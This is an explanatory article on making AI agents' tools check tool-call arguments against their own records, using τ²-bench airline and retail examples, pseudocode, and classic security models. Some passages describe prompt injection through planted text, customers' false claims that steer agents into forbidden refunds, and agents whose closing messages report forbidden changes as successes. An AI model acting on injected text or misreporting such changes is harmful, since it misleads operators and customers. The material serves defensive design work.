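# Tools that check a language model's claims against their own records

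## Tool calls, policies, and the arguments a model supplies

Companies now let language models act for them as well as answer questions. A model may change a booking, cancel an order or pay out a refund. To do this, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and ordinary software runs the function. That software can accept the arguments without checking them, or it can look up the order, the payment and the relevant rule itself. A re-verifying tool uses its own sources to establish the facts and rules its action depends on, and refuses a request that conflicts with them.

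Take an invented but ordinary case. A customer writes to an airline's chat assistant that the airline cancelled her Friday flight and that she wants her $420 back. The model behind the assistant already has the airline's written policy in its prompt, along with a list of functions it may call. It calls one to find her reservations and another to read the booking. Then it emits something like this:

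```
refund_booking(
  booking_id         = "Q7X2LM",
  amount             = 420.00,
  flight_status      = "cancelled_by_airline",
  policy_clause      = "full refund if airline cancels",
  customer_confirmed = true
)
```

A program parses the text, finds the function of that name, checks that the amount is a number, and runs the function. The function marks the booking as refunded in the database, issues the payment and returns "success". The model receives this result and generates a message telling the customer that her money is on its way. If the flight had left on time and she had missed it, every step would have run the same way, because none of them checks the departure recorded in the airline's flight table.

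*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle in two equations. At step *t* the model has a history *h*ₜ, which contains the user's query, general instructions, the policy document *P*, and all earlier reasoning, actions and observations. From this it produces new reasoning and an action, (*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = LLM(*h*ₜ). A tool function *g* executes the action and returns an observation, *o*ₜ = *g*(*a*ₜ), which joins the history. Only the first equation takes the policy as input, so unless a programmer has written a rule into *g*, the rule affects the database only through the model's reading of it. Liu and colleagues estimate that real policy prompts can reach about 50,000 tokens (word fragments), and some are too long for the model's input.

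### Five kinds of argument

The five arguments in the refund call serve different purposes, and a tool would have to check each against something different. The retail and airline policies for simulated customer service in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provide an example of each.

- A selector picks out what the action applies to, such as a booking or an order. The retail policy lets an agent serve only one customer per conversation, so an order number can be perfectly real and still be wrong, because the order belongs to somebody else.
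- A requested effect states what should change, and by how much. Sometimes a rule fixes the value. The airline's goodwill certificate for a cancelled flight is $100 times the number of passengers, so $300 on a booking for two is wrong whatever the customer said.
- A factual claim describes the world: the airline cancelled the flight. The airline has its own record of that.
- A justification names the clause or reason relied on. The retail policy accepts two reasons for cancelling an order, "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake", and no database holds a customer's motives.
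- A claim of approval asserts that someone entitled to agree did agree. Both policies require an explicit "yes" before the agent changes anything. The evidence for that "yes" sits in the conversation log, not among the orders or bookings.

These categories overlap. The airline's travel insurance pays out for health or weather reasons, so a customer who cites a storm is giving both a justification and a factual claim. Shortening the call does not remove the problem. The selector and effect specify what the tool should do, while the other arguments give the grounds on which the policy allows it. If the designer drops those arguments and has the model send only a booking number, the action still depends on the same grounds, but they remain in the model's reasoning, where the tool cannot check them.

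Before running a call, software normally checks it against a schema, which declares the arguments a function takes and the data type of each. This catches a missing amount or a misspelt field, but not a false value of the right type. The schema accepts `customer_confirmed = true` whether the customer agreed, refused, or was never asked. Restricting `flight_status` to a fixed list of values reduces the number of false values the model can supply but does not eliminate them. Checking that the booking number exists goes further because it consults a record, but it does not establish whether this customer owns the booking or whether the policy allows a refund.

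### Permissive and self-enforcing tools

Tools differ in how much they check beyond form and existence. A permissive tool runs any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. A self-enforcing tool checks the policy's preconditions itself and returns an error if they aren't met. τ²-bench includes both kinds of tool for nearly the same action.

Under the benchmark's airline policy, an agent may cancel a reservation if no part of it has been flown and one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. The cancellation tool checks none of this, and the policy document includes the warning "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met". *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes such a tool as one that may confirm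 that the reservation exists and then set its status to cancelled. The telecom policy has a similar warning about the tool that sends payment requests, which does not check whether the bill is overdue. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) points to an airline agent in the benchmark that can cancel a flight the passenger has already taken, and attributes this to the rule being in the prompt with nothing in the surrounding software to enforce it.

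By contrast, the retail cancellation tool itself checks the order's status, which must be "pending", and the reason for cancelling. If either check fails, the tool returns an error and leaves the order unchanged.

The tool reads the status from the order record, regardless of what the model outputs, but it only checks that the reason is on a list. A false reason therefore gets through if it is listed, though this does little harm here because the refund is the same either way. A tool could enforce every clause of a policy and still rely on the model for every fact. For example, it could test the clause "the airline cancelled the flight" against the `flight_status` argument the model supplies, whereas a re-verifying tool would test it against the flight table.

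### τ²-bench and its scores

τ²-bench supplies much of the experimental evidence on this subject because it combines written policies, permissive tools and a database that a program can inspect afterwards. One language model plays the agent, with a policy and a set of tools, and another plays the customer, with a private script. In one retail script, the customer wants to remove an air purifier from an order. If he can't, he will cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. The customer model has standing instructions to release information gradually and invent nothing.

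| Domain | Database | Agent's tools that write / read | Tasks | Errors by the simulated customer (critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 7 / 6 | 115 | 40% (12%) |
| Airline | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | 6 / 6 | 50 | 47% (13%) |
| Telecom | 4 customers, 9 lines, 5 plans | 6 / 7 | 114 | 16% (6%) |

The last column comes from human annotators who read sample conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both parts. A critical error is one that makes the task impossible to complete. About one in eight of the retail and airline samples had such an error, and even a better agent could not have completed those tasks. Telecom does better because the customer model there operates a simulated phone through 30 tools of its own, which ties its answers to the phone's actual state.

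Scoring depends mainly on the final state. For airline and retail, a program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and another check tests whether the agent told the customer what the task required. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) counts a run in these domains as a success only if it passes both. Telecom uses assertions about the end state, such as that the phone has service. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version in an open library of model tests, also has a grading model judge airline runs against goals written in ordinary language, and it includes a later banking domain where the agent must search a collection of policy documents. Because implementations vary, scores are safest to compare within one set-up.

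Comparing end states works well for studying policy violations. When the agent should refuse a request, the expected database is unchanged, so a forbidden cancellation shows up as a difference however well the conversation reads. But the comparison can't detect when an agent makes the right change without asking for the customer's "yes", because the database ends up the same as if the agent had asked.

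Since a company needs an agent that gets the same case right every time, the benchmark reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all of *k* independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If an agent solves a task in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. An agent that succeeds in four trials out of five scores 0.8 on that task for *k* = 1, 0.6 for *k* = 2 and zero for *k* = 5. In the airline runs of Reddy and colleagues, the small model GPT-4o-mini falls from 29.6% at *k* = 1 to 8.0% at *k* = 5. If all tasks were equally hard, five independent attempts at 29.6% would all succeed only about 0.2% of the time. So the model has a few tasks, four of the 50, that it solved in every trial, and many others where the outcome changes from run to run.

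The benchmark has become less useful for ranking models. In 2025 Barres and colleagues measured GPT-4.1 at 74% on retail, 56% on airline and 34% on telecom. Inspect Evals reports 82.5%, 58.0% and 93.9% for GPT-5, and Stanford AIMS Lab marks the benchmark as saturated on its *tau2-bench* page. The small gain on airline needs some caution because labelling errors in the earlier release capped the scores there, according to Reddy and colleagues, who used a corrected set of tasks. None of this affects the benchmark's use for comparing one model with and without a check on its tool calls.

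### Silent violations

When a model sends a forbidden request to a self-enforcing tool, the tool returns an error. The model can read the error and try something else, and the operator can find it in the logs. A permissive tool makes the change and returns "success". This is a silent violation, meaning a forbidden change that produces no error. The agent's closing message doesn't warn of it either, because the model that writes the message treated the change as allowed.

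Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini five times on each of the 50 airline tasks. They report that 78% of the failures they observed were wrong final states with no tool error. The plain runs contain 176 failures in 250 conversations. If the 78% applies to exactly those failures, about 137 conversations left the database in a wrong state without a tool error.

The 78% figure is an upper limit on silent violations, because a database also ends up wrong when the agent leaves out a change it should have made or books a permitted flight that the customer didn't ask for. No policy check would catch either mistake, and the gates that Reddy and colleagues later placed in front of the tools recovered only some of the failures. The figure does show, for one small model in one domain, that tool errors are an unreliable sign of failure. Running the agent again doesn't solve this in deployment, because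 each customer has one conversation and nothing in it shows whether it went wrong.

### Where false arguments come from

Hong and colleagues point out that either an attack or an honest mistake can break the rule "refunds above $50 require approval." The tool receives the same call in both cases, but the cause still matters to whoever has to prevent the next violation.

Often the model makes the error itself. It misreads a clause, multiplies by the wrong number of passengers, or fills in a confirmation it never got. Liu and colleagues tested this with synthetic policies in which the model had to work out each argument from nested if-then rules. With three types of task, three arguments each and rules one level deep, Qwen-3-32B succeeded 83% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84%. With twelve types of task, twelve arguments each and rules three levels deep, their success rates fell to 11% and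 0%. Newer models make fewer such errors. Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in τ²-bench cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%, which is still high for a business that pays refunds all day.

A user's false statement is a different problem, because the model may reason correctly from it. In task 48 of the airline set, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Real customers also misremember, with the same effect on the tool call. An instruction to trust the reservation record over the customer might well prevent some of these errors, since the record includes the booking time and the agent has a tool that reads it. Reddy and colleagues, who did not test such an instruction, probably go too far in arguing that a more forceful prompt cannot help when the model knows the rule but is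 wrong about the facts.

Arguments can also be wrong because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model reads to make it act against its user or operator. By design, the software adds whatever a tool returns to the model's context, where it influences later actions. A sentence hidden in an email or in the notes field of an order can therefore determine an argument, even if the customer is honest and the model is otherwise competent. A confused model makes errors more or less at random across the arguments, but an attacker who knows the tool will supply a correct order number, a plausible amount and a valid clause, and put the falsehood in whichever argument the tool does not check.

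## How a tool checks a request against its own records

A false argument in a call does harm only if the tool accepts it as given. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a program of the same name that treats every proposed call as untrusted data and checks it. The model cannot write policy rules or approval records into the places where the program looks for them.

For example, the airline in τ²-bench has a small tool called `send_certificate` that makes such a check before it gives a customer a travel certificate as compensation.

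### The certificate tool, before and after

The `send_certificate` tool takes a user number and an amount. *Soteria* (2026), which turns the airline policy into logical formulas, matches the user number against an earlier lookup of the customer's profile. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the reference solution to one airline task as `send_certificate(amount=50)`.

Liu and colleagues quote the full compensation rule from τ-bench, and its successor, τ²-bench, keeps the substance. A customer qualifies if she has silver or gold membership, travel insurance or a business-class ticket. If the airline cancelled a flight in her reservation, the agent may offer $100 per passenger. If a flight was delayed, the agent may offer $50 per passenger, but only if she wants to change or cancel the reservation, and only after the agent has done so. In both cases, the agent must confirm the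 facts and wait for her to ask for compensation.

If the tool is as permissive as the benchmark's cancellation tool, it amounts to this:

```
send_certificate(user_id, amount):                  # old
    user = users.find(user_id)
    add a certificate for this amount to user
    return "success"
```

Nothing in the call identifies a reservation or a flight, so a programmer could not add the rule to this function without changing its arguments. The airline does have a separate tool, `get_flight_status`, which appears in the tool list in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), but nothing forces the model to call it first. A rewritten version could look like this:

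```
send_certificate(reservation_id, amount):           # rewritten
    user = session.user                             # from the login
    begin transaction
        r = reservations.find(reservation_id)
        if r is missing or r.user_id != user.id:
            refuse("no such reservation for this customer")

        flights = r.flights + flights earlier removed from r
        status  = flight_table.status(flights)
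        paid    = certificates.find(reservation = r.id)
        rule    = policy.in_force("compensation")

        if paid exists:                 refuse("already compensated")
        if not rule.eligible(user, r):  refuse("customer not eligible")

        n = number of passengers in r
        if status includes "cancelled":
            due = rule.cancelled_rate * n           # $100 each
        else if status includes "delayed"
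                and the agent has changed or cancelled r:
            due = rule.delayed_rate * n             # $50 each
        else:
            refuse("no cancellation or delay that the rule covers")

        if amount != due:               refuse("amount must be", due)
        add certificate(user, r.id, due)
        write log entry
    commit
```

### What each step needs from the records

The arguments no longer include the user number because the model is a poor source for it. In the transcript that Liu and colleagues print, the simulated customer Sofia Kim types her user number into the chat and the agent opens her profile. Anyone who had seen that number could have done the same. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which decides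 whether that person is allowed to make it. A login authenticates the customer before the conversation starts, and the software around the model can pass the verified identity directly to the tool. *Soteria* requires the call to match an earlier lookup, which catches a model that mixes up two customers but doesn't catch an impostor.

The model has to supply the reservation number, since only the conversation shows which trip the customer means. The tool uses the number to find a record, then checks that the record's owner is the session's user. This check is easy to forget because an agent often uses the company's own database account, which can open every booking. In τ²-bench runs with five Qwen models, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 268 of which involved something that did not belong to the customer. The tool should give the same refusal whether a reservation is missing or belongs to somebody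 else, or a stranger could use it to find out which numbers exist.

The tool next checks the current facts, but these aren't enough for the certificate rule, which allows compensation for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. In Liu and colleagues' transcript, once the agent has moved Kim's return trip, her reservation lists only the new flights. A tool that read only the current reservation would find no delayed flight and would refuse a customer who had followed the rule. To avoid this false block (the refusal of a call that the policy allows), the tool needs the reservation's history.

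Earlier payments are also hard to check. Kim's profile lists a $250 certificate with its number, amount and type, but not why she received it, so the tool cannot tell whether the airline has already compensated her for a given trip. The rewritten version therefore stores the reservation with each certificate it issues, though older certificates will still lack that link. The printed compensation rule doesn't forbid paying twice, and none of *Soteria*'s four compensation formulas checks for an earlier certificate, so the designer has to notice the gap and decide what counts as a repeat. The pseudocode allows one certificate per reservation, which is too strict if the airline also cancels the replacement flight.

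The tool can then compute the amount. It has to match each rate to the condition for that rate, and *Soteria* shows how a formula can fail to do this. One of its rules requires the amount to equal either $100 or $50 per passenger, and another requires the agent to have seen a flight status of "cancelled" or "delayed". Neither rule links the higher rate to a cancellation, so two passengers on a delayed flight could receive $200, twice what the policy sets. The flight-status formula also doesn't require the flight to belong to the customer's reservation.

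After the comparison, the tool either performs the write or refuses it. The log entry should hold the facts as the tool read them, the version of the rule and both amounts, because the flight table may have changed by the time someone investigates. LeanGuard likewise keeps the facts recorded for each past action so that later tool output cannot replace them. A refusal needs enough detail for the model to act on. LeanGuard's refusals list the identifiers of the rules that failed and give a plain-language hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Experiments are needed to show how agents respond to such messages.

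### Three requests

Kim is a silver member, and one of her sample reservations is a business-class booking for two passengers from Orlando to Charlotte, with a change of planes in Boston. Suppose she asks for compensation three times.

Before the trip, the customer writes that the airline has cancelled it, although both flights are still due to leave. The airline later cancels the flight from Boston. The model multiplies by two flights as well as two passengers and asks the tool for $400. A week after receiving her money, the customer opens a new chat and asks for it again.

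| Call | What the records contain | Old tool | Rewritten tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200, false claim of cancellation | Both flights due to leave | Pays $200 | Refuses: no cancellation or delay |
| $400, true claim | One cancelled flight, two passengers, no linked certificate | Pays $400 | Refuses: amount must be $200. Pays $200 on a corrected call |
| $200, repeated claim | A $200 certificate linked to the reservation | Pays $200 | Refuses: already compensated |

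The old tool pays out $800 when the rule allows only $200, and returns "success" each time. A careful model would have avoided some of this by calling `get_flight_status`. Even a careful model would have more trouble catching the repeated claim, because the new conversation doesn't include the old one and the customer's profile doesn't show what her certificate was for.

### Removing the amount, comparing it, or quoting it

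The rewritten tool keeps the amount as an argument even though it computes the right figure itself. A designer might reasonably drop the argument and reduce the call to `send_certificate(reservation_id)`. The $400 error then could not reach the database, and the model would have less to get wrong.

But the amount also helps catch a wrong reservation number. Kim has a second booking, a solo trip to Denver. If a storm cancelled flights on both trips and the model sent the wrong reservation number, a request for $200 would conflict with the $100 due on the Denver trip, and the tool would refuse it. Without the amount, the tool would pay $100 for the wrong trip. Removing the amount from the request also hides any difference between the model's figure and the tool's. The model may already have told Kim to expect $400, and unless it reads the tool's reply closely, she will go on expecting that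 amount.

Comparing the figures adds a round whenever they differ. The check is also much less useful on the second attempt, because the refusal states the correct amount and the model only has to copy it. Leaving that amount out would be worse, because the model might then try amounts until one passed.

A third interface uses two functions. The first, such as `quote_compensation(reservation_id)`, runs all the checks, stores the result and returns a quote number with the amount. The model passes that number to `send_certificate(quote_id)`, which loads the stored amount. The model can choose the wrong quote but cannot alter the amount, and the customer can see the exact sum before the certificate is sent. `send_certificate` still has to check that the quote belongs to the session's user, hasn't expired and hasn't been used. It also has to read the facts again, because another department may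 have paid the customer since the quote was made.

Quotes suit actions where the customer agrees to a price that can change, such as changing a flight. For a certificate whose amount is set by a fixed rule, comparing the requested amount with the tool's own figure gives most of the protection without the need to maintain a store of quotes. Removing the argument makes sense when the figure has no bearing on what the customer has been told or has agreed to.

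### Refusing or correcting a mismatch

Some differences don't change the meaning, and a tool should correct them without comment. For example, Kim typed her user number with hyphens where the record has underscores, and a model may send 200.00 where the rule gives 200. On τ²-bench, LeanGuard stopped 72 calls because of the precision of a price in the code that prepares the facts for checking.

Amounts, payment methods and selectors are different, because the customer may have agreed to the value that the model sent. If the tool receives $400, pays $200 and returns "success", the database is correct, but the customer may still think the amount was $400. If the tool refuses the request instead, the model has a chance to correct what it told her.

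Sankar and colleagues tested automatic correction with a program that took 252 recorded refusals caused by argument values and searched for a nearby call that the policy would allow. It found one in 88 cases, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Of these corrected calls, 64 sent a refund to the order's original payment method, and 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. Although the policy permitted these calls, a customer would want to know before the airline charged her card. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so no agent received the corrections. In 22 cases the agent had later made the same corrected call itself, and the task succeeded in 16 of them, which suggests that the permitted call was often what the customer wanted.

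The researchers limit the search to edits that preserve the user's intent, and someone has to define which edits do. In their example, an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the model proposes to spend 70 more. The program can reduce that to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. The reduction makes sense for someone topping up a balance, but 40 units won't buy an item that costs 70. A tool can safely offer such a correction in its refusal and let the model suggest it to the customer.

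### A cited clause is a pointer

A call can also name the policy clause that supposedly justifies it, as the `policy_clause` argument did in the airline refund, but the model may have gotten that clause from the customer. In a test from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a simulated customer asks for a $50 certificate for "the inconvenience caused by the airline company" and calls this reasonable under the policy. The airline's rule doesn't compensate customers for inconvenience alone, but a model that believed the customer could cite the compensation clause and supply an amount that looks right.

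The tool should use the citation to find a clause, then test that clause's conditions against the records. The citation's identifier might match nothing, or match a version the airline has replaced. If the airline lowers its rate in May, the designer has to decide whether a customer who booked in March gets the old rate, and the policy store has to hold both versions with their dates.

Even a clause whose conditions all hold doesn't settle the matter, because another clause may forbid the action. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, handle this in FORGE, a monitor that checks an agent's actions against written rules. If any rule derives a denial, FORGE blocks the action even where another rule would allow it. LeanGuard's decision has a similar form. It allows a call exactly when

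(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (every check ran without error).

In this policy, a permit allows a class of actions in principle, and a requirement adds a condition, such as ownership. The tool has to check every clause that applies to the action, not only the one the model cites. The citation is still useful in the log, because a wrong one shows the operator how the model misread the policy.

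A programmer who writes a clause as code must also choose how to read it. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* describes a customer, Noah Muller, who complains about a delayed flight. His gold membership and travel insurance each make him eligible, and the benchmark's reference solution gives him $50. But it is unclear whether the clause permits a certificate at all, since it concerns a customer who "wants to change or cancel the reservation". The pseudocode above takes the strict reading and would refuse unless the agent had changed or cancelled his booking. A model might decide the case differently from one conversation to the next, whereas the tool will give the same answer every time, even if the programmer chose a bad reading.

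### Approval recorded outside the model

The policy requires a "yes" from the customer before a booking change. The tool cannot check for that "yes" in the bookings or the flight table, so `customer_confirmed = true` is only the model's claim.

LeanGuard replaces the model's claim of consent with a record that the model can't write. Before an action that needs consent, the software around the model stores a proposal containing the action, its arguments, the record it affects, the state of the data at that moment and the details shown to the customer. The customer's confirmation counts only for a call that matches the proposal, and only if the confirmation hasn't been revoked or already used. Agreeing to a $59 flight change therefore doesn't authorise a $109 change, or the same change twice. In tests on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, confirmations for sensitive actions also expired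 after ten minutes.

In Kim's conversation, the agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, proposed new return flights for $59 and an extra bag for $50, and she confirmed the total of $109. The agent then called one tool for the flights and another for the bag. A single-use approval would have to cover both calls as one proposal, or the software would have to record a separate approval for each.

The customer's confirmation also did not protect her from a mistake in the price. The policy gives Silver members flying economy two free bags, so she had agreed to pay for something she was entitled to for free. The tool still has to compute the fee even when the customer has approved the price.

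The weak point is the step that turns a conversation into a record. A user who replies "Sounds good, but is there anything cheaper?" has not agreed, and if a language model makes that judgement, its errors enter the records the tool checks against. Sankar and colleagues' formal proof does not cover this step. In their τ²-bench runs, a separate model call replaced the confirmation screen, and they found that some of the confirmations it generated were wrong.

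Having the user confirm with a button avoids the need to interpret a reply, provided that ordinary software draws the screen from the stored proposal. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* gives its agents a tool that displays web pages the model writes. Such a page is convenient for choosing a seat, but if it were used as a confirmation screen, it could show one price while the button approved a different one.

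### The gap between check and write

Suppose Kim asks for her $200 in two chats at once, one on her phone and one on her laptop. Each copy of the tool searches for an earlier certificate, finds none, and pays her $200. The airline has now paid $400, even though each check was correct when it ran.

If the check and the payment use the same database, the simplest remedy is to put them in one transaction, as the pseudocode does, so that the database treats the reads and the write as a unit. Under the default settings of many databases, however, two transactions can both find that no certificate exists and both create one. The strictest isolation setting prevents this by giving the same result as running the transactions one after the other. Alternatively, a uniqueness constraint that permits one certificate per reservation makes the second write fail.

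When separate programs do the checking and the writing, they can't easily share a transaction, but they can use a revision number instead. The checking program notes the revision of the records it reads and passes that number along with the call. If the revision has changed, the writing program rejects the call and the check runs again. LeanGuard computes the revision for each snapshot of the data from the state on which the decision depends, so an unrelated change elsewhere in the database need not force a fresh check. This method requires a writing tool that compares the revision numbers, which an existing permissive tool will not do.

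Neither method covers a payment through an outside bank, because no database can undo it. For these payments, the software can record a reservation before it sends anything. Once LeanGuard has recorded that it is about to send a single-use action, it blocks any further attempt, even if the first has not finished. It later records whether the action succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome, such as a timeout after which the money may or may not have gone. If the outcome is unknown, LeanGuard keeps the reservation in place, along with any quota the action used, and does not retry automatically. The customer may have to wait for an employee to find out what happened, but this is usually better than paying her twice.

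τ²-bench is unlikely to expose mistakes of this kind. Its airline agent serves one simulated customer and makes one tool call at a time, so a tool that ignores the race can score as well as one that handles it.

### When the check itself fails

A check depends on data and code that sometimes fail. If the flight table doesn't respond, a fail-closed tool withholds the certificate and a fail-open tool issues it.

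Reddy and colleagues made the gates in front of the benchmark's airline tools fail open. If a gate crashes, the software records the error and runs the original call, so a bug in the gate doesn't block valid calls. This is reasonable in an experiment on what the rules themselves achieve, but in a deployed system it gives an attacker a reason to look for an odd argument that crashes the gate.

Missing data can have the same effect without any crash, depending on how the programmer words the rule. FORGE treats any fact absent from its database as false. Take two ways of protecting the certificate tool:

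- deny the call unless the flight is on record as cancelled;
- deny the call if the flight is on record as on time.

The rules give the same result for a flight whose status is always one or the other. If the status is missing, the "unless" rule denies the call, while the "if" rule does not, so the outcome depends on FORGE's default setting. LeanGuard guards against this by treating an error as a separate result from "false" and allowing a call only if every relevant check ran without an error.

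Failing closed has drawbacks too, and one blocked call can make later calls fail. In the medical part of DTap, LeanGuard blocked calls to register patients, and most of the later calls failed because the patient didn't exist. In the harmless tasks alone, LeanGuard stopped 36,511 calls.

When a tool can't check its records, whether it refuses or proceeds should depend on which mistake is harder to repair. A customer can receive her certificate tomorrow, so refusing while the flight table is down does little harm. Blocking a bank card that its owner reports stolen is urgent and easy to reverse, so a broken check is a poor reason to refuse. An agent can also hand the case to an employee, and τ²-bench provides a tool for this. A refusal should distinguish "not allowed" from "could not check". Otherwise the model may tell a customer that she doesn't qualify when the database was unavailable.

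### In the tool, in a gate or in a gateway

The checks described so far mostly run inside the tool. This lets the check and the action share a single transaction, and it covers every caller, including a second agent or an employee's web page that uses the same function. But it requires changing the tool, which an airline that buys its booking system from a supplier may not be able to do. The tool can also use only the information in its arguments and records, so it needs access to the login and to the store of approvals.

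A gate is a check between the model and the tool that can refuse a call before it runs, without any change to the tool itself. Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the database state, and returns "allow" or "reject". Their software runs the gates in order, and the first rejection replaces the tool's result with a structured reason. A gate can also use the conversation history, and one of theirs blocks changes to any record that the agent has not read in the current session. A gate covers only the calls that pass through that agent's software. It also finishes before the tool starts, so a record can change between the check and the write, and the tool will not detect this unless it compares revisions.

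A gateway is a separate service that carries calls from many agents to many tools. It gives the operator one place to set rules and keep logs, and lets the operator see more of the agents' activity than any single tool could record. FORGE, for example, records which messages, tool results and approvals may have influenced an action, even across several agents. A rule can then block an outgoing email that depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, even if each step looks harmless by itself.

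A gateway often lacks the business data. Palumbo and colleagues note that their enforcement depends on intercepting actions before they take effect and on facts that describe the events accurately. To decide on Kim's certificate, a gateway would need access to the flight table and the reservations. Without that access, it could check that the agent may call `send_certificate` and that the amount is below a limit, but it would not catch the false claim of cancellation.

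Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding at each tool call whether to allow it, rather than relying on a broad credential issued at the start. All three placements can do that. In the certificate example, the checks on the amount and the earlier payment belong in the tool, next to the records and inside the transaction. Rules about the conversation fit better in a gate, and rules about where information may flow need a gateway. An operator can combine the placements, but must then maintain any duplicated rule in each place it appears.

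## What security theory guarantees, and on what assumptions

Computer security researchers studied how a system can let an untrusted program request changes to important data long before language models existed. Their work supports most of the design choices in the rewritten certificate tool. It also helps identify when a tool can run every check correctly and still pay out money the airline doesn't owe.

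### The reference monitor and complete mediation

In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, which stands between programs and data and decides whether to allow each access. According to the lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, it gets control at every event that matters to the policy, blocks any that would violate it, and is protected from tampering. Anderson also wanted the monitor to be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. This is a good reason not to use a language model as the monitor, because nobody can test its behaviour across all possible conversations. A function as short as the rewritten `send_certificate` comes much closer to meeting Anderson's requirement.

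*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) made checking every access a general design principle, called complete mediation. It applies during maintenance and crash recovery as well as in normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing an earlier check's result to save time, since the permission may have changed. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, is to deny access unless a rule permits it.

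These principles mainly concern whether a user may access an object. Kim is allowed to open her own reservation and receive certificates, so a monitor that checked only her access rights would accept her false claim that the airline had cancelled her flight.

### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse access that it legitimately has. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing data.

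The compiler ran with two sets of permissions, one from the user and one from its own installation, and it had no way to specify which set to use for a given file. Hardy explains that checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between the two sets, but some programs soon needed more than two.

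An airline's refund tool is in a similar position if it runs under the company's database account. If the tool doesn't check that a trip belongs to the customer, the customer can use the airline's permissions to reach somebody else's trip. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the same problem, in which an agent acts on text from an untrusted source, such as an email, with the authority of the person who gave it the task.

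Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. The compiler would have held one capability for its statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. An airline could similarly give the agent references only to the logged-in customer's bookings. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different. They also formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

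A capability would stop Kim from naming a stranger's booking but not from making a false claim about her own. To prevent false claims, the airline needs a model of which changes to its data are correct.

### Clark and Wilson's integrity model

Clark and Wilson observed in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that most work on computer security dealt with keeping information secret. Businesses usually care more about keeping their data correct, so Clark and Wilson built a model from commercial accounting practice. Their paper prompted a three-day workshop later that year, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

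They drew on two practices. In a well-formed transaction, staff change data only through procedures that keep it consistent, as when a bookkeeper matches every debit with a credit. Under separation of duty, different people carry out the parts of one operation. When a company buys something, for example, it divides up the work of authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the invoice and authorising payment. The payment should go out only if the earlier steps were done properly. Whoever pays the supplier relies on colleagues' records instead of the supplier's word that the goods arrived.

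The model divides data into constrained data items, whose correctness the business wants to protect, and unconstrained data items, which include anything a user types. Only a transformation procedure, meaning a program that people have examined and certified, may change constrained data. Suppose that *s* is a state of the data, *u* is an input and *T* is a procedure. Certification has to establish that

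if *s* is valid, then *T*(*s*, *u*) is valid, for every possible *u*.

A separate integrity verification procedure confirms that the data are valid at the start. If certified procedures then make all the changes, every later state is valid too. The old certificate tool cannot provide this guarantee, because a false amount is enough to make the airline's valid data invalid.

The words "for every possible *u*" matter most for a tool that takes its input from a language model. Under Clark and Wilson's rule, a procedure that accepts unconstrained data must either convert it to constrained data through a valid transformation or reject it. A model's tool call consists entirely of unconstrained data, so the rule applies to each of its arguments.

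The certificate tool treats a reservation number as trusted after checking ownership, and an amount as trusted after checking it against its own figure. It never treats a statement that the airline cancelled the flight as trusted, and reads the flight table instead.

Some statements have no record to check them against, such as a retail customer's claim to have ordered by mistake. The tool can still store "the customer gave this reason", which is accurate if the customer did. It would be a mistake to store the reason itself as an established fact and let a later procedure pay extra money because of it.

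| Part of the model | In the certificate tool |
|---|---|
| Constrained data | Reservations, flight table, certificates, approvals, policy versions, log |
| Unconstrained data | The chat, the model's arguments, free text in notes and emails |
| Transformation procedure | The rewritten `send_certificate` |
| Integrity verification procedure | A nightly job that looks for certificates with a wrong amount, a missing reservation or a duplicate |
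| Permitted combinations of user, procedure and data | Kim may use `send_certificate` on her own reservations |
| Append-only log | An entry with enough detail to reconstruct each payment |
| Separate certifier | An employee who approves changes to the tool and can't use it to issue certificates |

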